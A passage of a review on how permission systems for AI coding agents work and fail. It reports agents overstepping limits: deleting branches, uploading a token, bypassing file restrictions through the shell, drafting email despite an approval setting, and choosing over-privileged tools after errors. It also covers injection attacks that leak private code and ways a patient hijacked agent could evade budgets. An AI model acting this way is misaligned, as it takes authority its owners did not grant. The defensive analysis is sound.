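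The share of refusals more than halved in five months, from 7% to 3%. One might have expected it to rise, because as users turn their routine approvals into standing rules, the requests that still produce a prompt should be less routine and so more likely to be refused. Users may have become less attentive, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad actions. The product was also gaining users quickly, so the two figures probably describe different groups of people.

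Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It had a commercial reason to emphasize reflexive approval, since both articles promote auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most of the prompts. The counts may well be right, but neither article explains how Anthropic made them, and nobody outside the company can check them.

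Anthropic also compares commands with plans. Claude Code can propose a plan for the user to approve, and users rejected 39% of these. This shows that users do refuse proposals, but not necessarily that they review plans more attentively than commands, because one bad step is enough to reject a plan. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would object to a 16-step plan about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>). People may also reject a plan because the agent misunderstood what they wanted, which is unrelated to safety.

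### Why a 97% approval rate does not prove inattention

Suppose 970 of every 1,000 requests are harmless and 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves the 970 and refuses the 30, so the approval rate is 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random, without reading any, has the same approval rate.

| Reviewer (invented numbers) | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
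|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 941 of 970 | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Refuses only harmless requests | 940 of 970 | 30 of 30 | 97% |

More generally, let *h* be the share of requests that are harmless, *a* the share of harmless requests that the user approves, and *m* the share of harmful requests that the user approves. The approval rate is

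*A* = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*m*.

Anthropic has published *A*, but the danger depends on *m*. When *h* is 0.97, *A* could be 0.97 whether *m* is 0, 1 or anything in between.

Harmful requests are probably rarer than the 3% of requests that users refuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made by other companies' software, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is only a rough guide, because irreversible actions are not necessarily harmful and these were not Claude Code prompts. But if one request in 1,000 deserved refusal for safety reasons, at least 29 of the 30 refusals would concern harmless requests. Users would mostly be refusing for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach.

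The approval rate therefore can't show whether people read the prompts. To find out, researchers need requests that they already know should be approved or denied, so Anthropic also planted dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

### Broad rules and sessions without checks

Settings are better evidence than approvals, because a user who writes a rule is deciding about future requests. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow every shell command. Many more allow any command that starts an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. Such a rule allows practically anything, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

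Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allow every command and 43% for rules that allow an interpreter, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of users who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who had written a rule had let the agent run arbitrary code; in the second, about half had. Over-granting was common either way, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

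This supports the first prediction, that agents would get broad authority, but the authority was granted differently. The critics expected builders to grant it at the start, whereas Claude Code starts with narrow permissions and its users widen them. Anthropic says that many users set up these broad rules for convenience. A developer who wants to stop approving one test script can allow all Python commands, but that rule will still apply if an injected instruction leads the agent to run a different script.

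Evidence from outside Anthropic supports this. *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), by the security company UpGuard, analysed 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories to see what permissions developers had given the agent. The title is broader than the result. According to SecurityBrief UK, the one in five are developers who let the agent delete files without restriction.

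UpGuard sells security products, and people who publish their local settings may be less careful than most. Still, anyone can collect such files. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* suggests using them to compare projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise agents closely.

The approach in *Promises, Perils* (2026) would let researchers work without a vendor's records, but a settings file shows what a developer allowed without showing how much thought they gave it.

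The third prediction is that users will switch the checks off. Anthropic reports that about 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That group includes both people who once silenced prompts for a code formatter and people who never see a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off, which is more telling.

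A quarter of sessions is a lot of unchecked work, but the share of users who turn the checks off may be much smaller. Suppose one user in ten opens ten sessions a day with the checks off, and the other nine each open three with the checks on. Then 10 of the 37 sessions, or 27%, begin without checks. Some of the real unchecked sessions may also have run inside an isolated environment, where skipping the prompts is reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't count those separately.

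The figures also don't show why people did it. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. This is the mechanism the critics describe, but it is one customer's account in a product announcement.

### Auto-approval and interruption

Anthropic's February study of autonomy gives a more favourable account of similar behaviour. It covers people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had reached 750 sessions.

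Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that people begin by checking each action beforehand and later let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience. A user had to open about five sessions a day to reach 750 before the study appeared, and such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically that the agent was about to use something it shouldn't. People who interrupt are evidently watching the work, but they may not be checking how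 the agent uses its authority.

The same study has rare data on under-grant in real use. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to ask the user to choose between approaches, 12% to ask for missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval or confirmation. These are shares of the stops, so they don't show how many tasks lacked a needed permission. They suggest that the agent would still have many questions without any permission prompts.

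Complex tasks seem to get less supervision. In the sample of other companies' software, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

*AI Agent Autonomy*, published in an analytics company's newsletter, jellyfishresearch, reports a much steeper decline, based on Claude Code logs from the company's clients. People were involved for at most 30% of the time in 9% of ordinary turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of this follows from the definition of a turn, which ends when the user next types something, so a turn can hardly last over an hour unless the user mostly leaves the agent alone. The logs also don't show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding information.

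### Reports of lost and leaked files

Stepping in later works only if the user notices the problem in time and can undo it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 products. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a national vulnerability database. Confirmed harm to someone appears in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without a demonstrated effect.

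Among the reports of harm and attacks with a clear outcome, 40% involved damage that nobody could fully repair. Most users noticed the problem at once, but in 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An interruption may come too late when the damage can't be fully repaired.

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge the request. Six reports involved both. One prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed a long chain of shell commands for replacing a word in a file outside the project. It also included an option to allow the editing command on any file without further prompts. Another prompt was for running a Python set-up script, which looks routine but can contain any code.

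The 80 cases of automatic approval are weak evidence that it causes harm, because nobody can calculate the risk from failures without knowing how many auto-approved sessions ended well. The cases make up 28% of the reports, only slightly more than the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began with the checks off. The two figures aren't really comparable, though, since the reports span many products and an earlier period, and a person describing a lost folder may not mention which mode was on.

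Zhong and colleagues also attribute 130 reports to rigid policies, which permit damage when they are loose and block work when they are strict. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, switched off its deletion protection to clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. As the critics predict, the user removed a check because it obstructed a legitimate task, but did so after a single blocked task rather than a long series of prompts.

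Failures in the software around the model were a cause in 218 reports, and mistakes by the model were a cause in 168. A report could have several causes. More careful users would therefore have prevented only some of the damage. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's built-in file tools failed because the agent could do the same thing with a shell command.

### How developers say they decide

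Logs record which button a user clicked but not why. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. About a third said they looked mainly at which file the request named.

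Users' attention varied with the request. About 77% said they took more care when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. So a developer who approves forty test runs without much thought may still consider a deletion carefully, and an average approval rate would not show this. But 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests all looked similar.

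Other interviewees gave reasons unrelated to the request. One often approved without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a wish to have the same thing approved in future.

This is a problem for any system that learns a developer's preferences from past clicks, as the phone model did from its users' answers. A "don't ask again" button at least refers explicitly to future requests, but it appears when the user most wants to get back to work.

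A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish "don't take this action" from "don't pursue this approach at all".

Many respondents could still name firm limits that did not depend on the task. About 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% would never allow access to email or other personal information, and 56% would never grant administrator rights. An owner could write limits like these into an envelope before work begins. But 67% said they were less willing to grant a request that did not fit the task, and they can only judge whether a request fits when it arrives.

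The developers were describing their own behavior, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts, social media and online forums, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. The survey is more useful for showing the variety of reasons behind an approval than for estimating how common each one is.

### The choices that products offer

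Users may switch off permission prompts because they dislike the alternatives. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users before auto mode could answer prompts, skip them all, or work in a sandbox that needed new configuration for each added capability. Michael and Roesner found a similar pattern when they tried the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask the user frequently or to decide automatically in ways the user could barely see or control.

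Sometimes an agent acted without asking even though its setting implied that it would ask. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's email permission to "Needs approval", and it created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so they had no way to require a prompt. ChatGPT's agent mode works through a remote browser, and they could not set permissions for that browser, which opened Gmail freely. Codex disclosed its automated reviewer more openly and left it off by default, but users could turn it on only for all of a session's tools at once.

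These observations cover five closed products that change often, so some details may already be out of date. They still complicate the prediction that users will disable the checks, because a product can remove a prompt without the user deciding anything.

Of the 21 research proposals in the same survey, twelve try to spare users the work of writing detailed policies, twelve enforce policies by fixed rules or by asking the user, without leaving the decision to a model, and eleven define their policies formally. None fully combines all three features, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

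Commercial agents generally do better at letting users withdraw permissions, which is important if people often approve without thinking. Claude Cowork was an exception. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without that access, but the old session stayed in the app's history and still had access when they reopened it.

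## Designs that let an agent request more authority within set limits

In several recent designs, an agent starts with a small set of permissions and requests more when the task requires them. A program outside the language model checks each request against limits the owner has fixed. If the request passes, the agent gets the permission for a limited time or for the rest of the task. Because the permission expires automatically, the user doesn't have to remember to withdraw it.

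A request within the set limits still needs a decision, which some designs leave to a person and others to a fixed rule. The most detailed design gives the agent a budget and deducts from it when the agent receives extra authority.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues call their design elastic least privilege because authority stretches during a task and then returns to its baseline. A trusted program, the issuer, stands between the agent and services such as GitHub and lends the agent anything beyond the baseline. It handles each request in four steps:

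1. If the permission lies outside the envelope, the issuer refuses it.
2. If the permission would complete a combination of powers that the organisation forbids, the issuer refuses it.
3. The issuer works out what the agent's borrowed permissions would then cost per minute. If the budget could not sustain that cost for ten minutes, the request goes to the owner.
4. If the budget is sufficient, the issuer grants a lease of at most 60 minutes for reading a repository or 20 minutes for writing to one.

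The owner therefore sees only the requests that exceed the agent's budget. The times, like the other numbers in the proposal, are illustrative.

The main forbidden combination, taken from an existing guideline called the Agents Rule of Two, is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending data out or changing something elsewhere, all in one session. Text that an agent has read stays in its context after its read permission expires, so the issuer counts every one of these properties that the session has ever had. For example, an agent cannot read private code, give up the permission and then publish what it read.

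To set the price, Parkinson and colleagues give each borrowed permission *g* a power *w*<sub>g</sub>, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* · Σ<sub>g</sub> *h*<sub>g</sub> *w*<sub>g</sub>.

The multiplier *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties. It equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the nearest combination's properties that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, *s* is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two, so the second property doubles the price of everything the agent has borrowed, including permissions it obtained earlier. A third property would make the price infinite, but the issuer will already have refused the request at step 2.

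The other multiplier, *h*<sub>g</sub>, makes repeated requests more expensive. With the illustrative settings,

*h*<sub>g</sub> = 1 + 0.25 Σ<sub>j</sub> 2<sup>−(t<sub>g</sub> − t<sub>j</sub>)/30</sup>,

where *t*<sub>g</sub> is the time of the request in minutes and the *t*<sub>j</sub> are the times of all earlier requests, including refused ones. Each earlier request adds a surcharge of up to 25%, which halves every 30 minutes. The budget holds at most 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. If it runs out, the issuer takes back everything above the baseline.

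### The GitHub simulation

Parkinson and colleagues ran a short simulation of the coding assistant with its 50 repositories, 48 of them private. They chose the parameters to make the model's behaviour visible and warn against treating the output as an empirical result. Because they also chose the agent's moves, the simulation shows how the rules treat a given series of requests, but not which requests a real agent would make.

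In the build fix, the agent borrows read access to the code of a public repository at 1.5 units a minute and looks for the fault. After six minutes it requests write access, which raises the rate to about 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it submits the repair and returns both permissions, having used 93 units. An agent that requested both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

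About two-thirds of that saving comes from returning the permissions early. An agent that requested both at the start and returned them after the same 12 minutes would have used 12 × 12 = 144 units. Requesting write access later saves the remaining 51.

In the second case, the agent is summarising public issues when it reads an injected instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It starts requesting read access to one private repository a minute. The issuer grants the first eight requests, while the agent's budget use climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. The remaining budget is too small for the ninth, so the issuer refers that request to the owner and combines it with the next 21. The owner sees a single request to read 22 private repositories for a summary of public issues, which is plainly odd. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access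 to the first eight repositories.

By then the agent had read private code, so the budget did not prevent the intrusion. The rule against the forbidden combination stopped the leak. The agent tried twice to open a pull request on the public repository, and the issuer refused both times because the session already had untrusted input and sensitive data. The second refusal came after the agent had lost its access to the private code, so it depended on the issuer keeping a record of what the session had read.

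The budget does give a firm limit on how much extra authority an agent can hold. Let *e*<sub>t</sub> be the total power of the agent's borrowed permissions at time *t*. Over any period from *t*<sub>0</sub> to *t*<sub>1</sub>,

∫ *e*<sub>t</sub> d*t* ≤ *b* + *r*(*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>0</sub>) + Δ,

where *b* is the budget at the start, *r* is the refill rate and Δ is any extra credit the owner approves. With a full budget and no extra credit, the limit for an hour is 600 + 300 = 900. That would cover at most 15 read permissions held for the whole hour, and fewer in practice because the multipliers raise the price. The limit holds even if the model ignores the prices. But it restricts the amount of authority and its duration, and an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend forbidding anything irreversible outright or requiring approval for each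 use.

The guarantees also assume that every action the agent can take passes through the issuer and that every tool's label is correct. If a tool that can send data out is labelled as unable to, the agent can assemble the forbidden combination without the issuer detecting it.

The combination rule can also block legitimate open-ended work. Suppose the failing build belongs to a public application and the fault might be in a private library. The baseline already includes reading public issues, which count as untrusted input. Once the agent reads the library, it can no longer write to the application, even if the fault turns out to be there. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for moving private code into a public repository. They suggest an exception approved by the owner, or a trusted step that cleans the data and passes it to a separate session.

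### Narrowing automatically and widening with approval

A simpler rule is to let an agent's permissions narrow without approval but require approval to widen them. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that follows this rule. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice, so the request alone doesn't show which permissions the agent will need. A model reads the request and writes a first policy that allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes a wider policy that lets the agent read recent email, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. This policy takes effect only after approval.

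When the agent has found the Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages to that recipient only, and Progent applies the change without asking. To distinguish the two kinds of change, Progent uses a solver, a program that compares policies as logical formulas. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

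One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model that updates the policy might detect the attack. If it doesn't, it will propose adding permission to send email, and the solver will classify this as widening the policy. The approver can then refuse the change.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful on legitimate tasks on both benchmarks. These results are much stronger evidence than the elastic simulation because real models made the requests.

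Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so Shi and colleagues conclude that involving people would add little burden. But AgentDojo's tasks are short, and Progent checks whether to update its policy after each tool result. At the same rate, a 200-step task would need about 12 approvals. The rate might also be higher on tasks where more of the needs emerge late.

The solver can show that a policy has grown, but not whether the growth is legitimate. In the example, both the real need and the attack arrive in emails. An approver can tell them apart only by knowing that the user asked the agent to follow Alice's list and no other instructions. Shi and colleagues let the owner send expansions of the policy to a person, refuse them all or approve them all. Refusing them all would stop the agent from carrying out Alice's list, and approving them all would let the attack through whenever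 it deceived the model that updates the policy.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can't give an attacker new ones, but a misled model could remove a permission that the task needs, and restoring it would require approval.

### How far one approval should extend

Anyone who approves a request also needs to know which later requests the approval will cover. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) criticizes "Always Allow" buttons that cover a whole tool. A user who clicks one to let an agent search a folder of sales material may unknowingly let it search the home directory, because both searches use the same tool.

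The ConLeash system offers the user a choice of boundaries. For example, when the agent first tries to search for pricing data, the user can allow searches of only the current file or of the whole sales folder. ConLeash describes each call the agent makes by four features: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what effects the call has. If a later call stays within an approved boundary on all four, ConLeash allows it without asking the user. A search of the home directory falls outside the boundary, so ConLeash prompts the user again with new options for widening it.

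The user can also state firm prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so the agent cannot get around this rule by compressing a file before emailing it. The prohibitions set the outer limit on the agent's authority, and the user can write them without knowing which files the task will require.

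Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls from 13 real MCP servers. It allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's approval. In 50 real agent sessions, with 1,435 calls in total (about 29 per session), it detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings (95.5%). If every detected crossing led to a question, users would answer five or six questions per session, far fewer than one per call. An agent working all day would still interrupt its user often.

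Sixteen people also tried both ConLeash and ordinary tool-level prompts. They chose "Always Allow" with a boundary in ConLeash 3.5 times as often as unrestricted "Always Allow" in the ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. All 16 trusted ConLeash more than letting a model decide.

These results suggest that people will use narrower options if software offers them at the right moment, though with 16 participants the exact ratio means little. People who grant standing permission more often will also see fewer later requests, so the benefit depends on whether they choose suitable boundaries, and a preference for the interface doesn't show that they do.

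A boundary may also suit the current request but not the next one. According to Michael and Roesner, two of the proposals in their survey update a policy from the user's answers during a task but give the user no way to prevent or undo the update. Such a system applies one answer to all later circumstances. Based on their interviews, Salerno and colleagues make a related recommendation that boundaries stay in place when the agent changes its plan.

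*AC4A* (2026) describes a system that, after a refusal, shows the user which part of the requested access existing permissions do not cover. This makes it easier to grant only the missing part. Even with a button for withdrawing permissions, though, removing one of two overlapping calendar permissions can leave the access in place through the other, so the user has to notice the overlap and remove both.

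In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a test platform for comparing designs that involve the user to different degrees. They implemented six permission assistants and ran them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input considerably strengthened privacy and security in some cases, and help from a model could reduce the user's effort in deciding. No assistant did best in every setting.

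One example shows why it is hard to find a single rule for extending approvals to new cases. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent can't tell whether the sender is a relative. The user probably can, but that answer is a poor guide for judging the next stranger who claims to be family. Because programs played the users, the comparison can show how a design would perform if people behaved in a particular way, such as answering carelessly when tired, but not how often they behave that way or how much effort it takes them to answer a prompt.

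### Scope requests and per-task ceilings

The Model Context Protocol includes a basic form of escalation request called step-up authorization. If an agent's token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the server can respond with a challenge, and the program running the agent can request a token with the additional scope. An owner can therefore start with a token that has few scopes and add more as the task requires them.

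However, scopes are broad, as GitHub's classic token shows. Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, that the protocol's authorization layer sets no policy for individual tools or the details of a call. Li and colleagues write that the protocol requires a user's explicit consent to tool calls but cannot enforce this itself. It also provides no way to limit consent to particular details or to withdraw it later.

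Cloudflare's design would let such a request succeed only under a ceiling fixed for the individual task. Somebody first writes a template for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system takes the permissions that are in the template and held by both the person who started the task and the agent service, then applies any restrictions set by the owners of the resources. The resulting ceiling cannot rise while the task is running. A person may approve a risky action within the ceiling, but anything beyond it requires a newly authorised task.

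Under elastic least privilege, authority starts small and can grow, whereas in Cloudflare's design it starts at the ceiling and can only shrink. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that checks a payment processor's report against two company ledgers every night. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a result to the finance team. Once the report arrives, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and to support cases before the model sees any of the contents. One of the ledgers contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow it but fails because it no longer has access to support cases.

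The agent can still finish its job because it keeps one very narrow output, a status and some totals posted to a fixed channel with no field for free text. An owner could use the same idea to relax the elastic design's ban on combinations, which blocks all output once a session has read both untrusted and sensitive material. But someone has to know in advance what form the result will take, which is reasonable for a nightly report and much harder for a repair to unfamiliar code.

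The fixed ceiling is also awkward when an investigation leads somewhere unexpected. If the fault is in a library that the template left out, the agent has to stop, and someone has to authorise another task. Protected information can pass to the new task only through an input that carries the same restrictions, or after an authorised process has cleared it. This avoids letting text the agent has just read widen its authority, but a person has to step in again and make a broader decision than a permission prompt would have required.

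Silverlock presents a reference architecture with a worked example and no measurements. It doesn't show how often real tasks would hit the ceiling.

### Who sets the envelope, and from what evidence

All these designs require the owner to decide beforehand how much authority the agent can obtain. In the GitHub simulation, the envelope covered all 50 repositories, so the injected instruction could obtain private code without anyone's approval. A smaller envelope would have stopped it from reading the code but might also have excluded the repository needed for a later repair.

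Limiting how data may move, instead of listing what a task may use, can reduce the guesswork. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. The researchers concede that this set is often unknown in advance. In their system, SEAgent, an owner labels each tool, data source and agent with security attributes and writes rules about which may pass information to which. The system can then block an action, allow it or ask the user.

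None of the attacks in Ji and colleagues' tests succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. This supports the idea that an owner can set a useful limit without predicting a task's needs. But the researchers assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input leads it to, so their model doesn't cover an agent that overreaches by itself.

Records of past work can also help owners set an agent's baseline permissions. Parkinson and colleagues propose software that looks for permissions an agent borrows in a large share of its recent tasks and suggests adding them to the baseline, and that suggests removing permissions that go unused. Cloudflare's design does much the same with templates. Both leave the decision to an owner, and neither proposal includes a test of how well the reviews work. Silverlock warns that an attacker can repeat a forbidden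 action until it looks routine, and that an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. Owners would get evidence about common needs, but the unusual needs of open-ended tasks would remain the hardest to plan for.

### Hijacked agents that make routine-looking requests

The simulated attacker was conspicuous because it requested a new repository every minute, but a more patient one could do better. Under the same illustrative settings, suppose a hijacked agent requests access to one private repository every ten minutes, copies selected contents into its context and gives up the permission after a minute. The surcharge for repeated requests would never quite double the base charge. Each read would use less than 6 units of the budget, which would regain 50 before the next one. The agent could go through all 48 private repositories in eight hours without ever having to ask the owner.

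The ban on combining properties would still stop the agent from publishing the code through a channel the issuer knows about. But the budget would add almost no protection, because it responds to bursts and to authority held for a long time. Parkinson and colleagues list splitting large demands into small requests among the attacks that still need study. They also note that a hijacked agent could deliberately use up the budget to stop legitimate work.

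When a request does reach a person, they may struggle to tell whether it is malicious. A request for access to twenty-two private repositories looks suspicious when the task is to summarize public issues, but a request for one private repository during a build fix does not. Parkinson and colleagues propose basing the explanation on the issuer's facts and combining related requests into one question. The benefit of combining requests is plausible but untested. They suggest user studies to compare combined questions with separate prompts, measuring how often owners approve malicious requests and how long they take to answer.

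Labelling a tool wrongly matters more here than pricing it wrongly, because the ban on combinations provides most of the protection. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a method, also untested, in which a model proposes labels and an ordinary program checks them against each tool's scopes and, where available, its code.

### Agents that take more authority than they need

An envelope works best if the agent requests the narrowest permission that is sufficient. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests the closely related habit of using ordinary tools when they are sufficient. Each of its 544 scenarios gives a model a task, three ordinary tools and three tools with more privilege. Any of the six can complete the task, and human reviewers discarded scenarios in which an ordinary tool was not sufficient. On this benchmark, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged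 tool in more than 30% of cases.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. One of the powerful tools writes directly to the database, and another uses master credentials to update every company directory.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran two small Qwen models with and without temporary tool failures. In the runs with failures, the first call to each ordinary tool returned an error, such as a maintenance notice, but a second call would have succeeded. Without the failures, the models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With them, 56.6% and 63.4% of runs turned to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.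 Most of the excess use of powerful tools was therefore a reaction to failure. Real tools may fail less often, but an agent whose request for more authority has just been refused is in a similar position and may also look for a more powerful way around the obstacle.

The same experiment tested the simplest remedy, telling the agent how much privilege each tool carries. The researchers labeled every tool description with the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry at the same level, both alone and combined with the labels. The table gives results for the five larger of the eight models tested. A premature choice means using a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Safe completion means finishing without using a powerful tool.

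| Model | Premature, no help | Premature, labels | Premature, instruction | Premature, both | Safe completion, no help | Safe completion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
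| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Privilege labels reduced premature choices on every model with much room to improve. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time did not reduce them on any of these models, so the reduction came from the information about privilege. In 100 scenarios with the two small Qwen models, replacing 30% of the privilege values with random numbers preserved most of the effect, so the information did not have to be exact.

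The improvement is smaller than the drop in premature choices suggests, because the benchmark doesn't count a choice as premature if the model has tried each ordinary tool once before using a powerful one. Kimi K2.5 made a premature choice in 18.0% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. On four of the models, labels alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B's rate of premature choices fell by 19.3 percentage points, but its rate of delayed use rose by 15.1 points. The instruction did more than the labels to make models retry an ordinary tool, and the two together worked best on most models.

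Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose a powerful tool, but without help it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An owner might prefer that to a direct edit of the database, but somebody would still have to finish the work.

This experiment tests part of the proposal for elastic least privilege, which called for comparing agents given no signal, an instruction, visible costs, or visible costs with an enforced budget. The labels were a simplified version of visible costs, since each tool's cost stayed the same whatever the agent had already done. The models also chose among tools they already had, with no budget to spend and nothing to return. It remains untested whether an agent would ask for less, or give permissions back early, if running out of budget stopped its work. ToolPrivBench proposes additional training to make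 models prefer less privilege. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a later study that trained a small model this way found that an instruction to follow least privilege helped more after the training than before.

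## Designs in which a model decides the agent's requests

Most of the designs that grant authority during a task still send some requests to a person. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex now offer the option of having a second model, an automated reviewer, decide whether to allow risky actions. The owner doesn't have to list permissions in advance, because the reviewer judges each action when the agent proposes it. But the reviewer must still work out whether the user's request covers the action, and it has the most trouble with this in the published tests.

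### How Claude Code's auto mode handles an action

Anthropic released its version as a trial for Team customers on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The company had logged misbehaviour by its own agents. One had deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another had uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to agents going too far while trying to help, and it tuned auto mode mainly to catch such overreach and honest mistakes.

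When the agent proposes an action, auto mode handles it as follows:

1. If the action uses a tool that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, or matches one of the user's standing rules, it goes ahead. Auto mode ignores standing rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder generally go ahead too, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
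3. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the starting of sub-agents. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage says to block, the second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also says to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue, not a way around the refusal. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the session ends.

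The reviewer follows a written policy that lists more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or searching for usable credentials. The policy also lists some exceptions and describes which systems the user trusts, which by default is only the current code repository. An owner can edit all three parts, so the policy serves as a rough limit on the agent's authority, written in plain language. Writing it requires some idea of which actions would be harmful, but not of which files a task will need.

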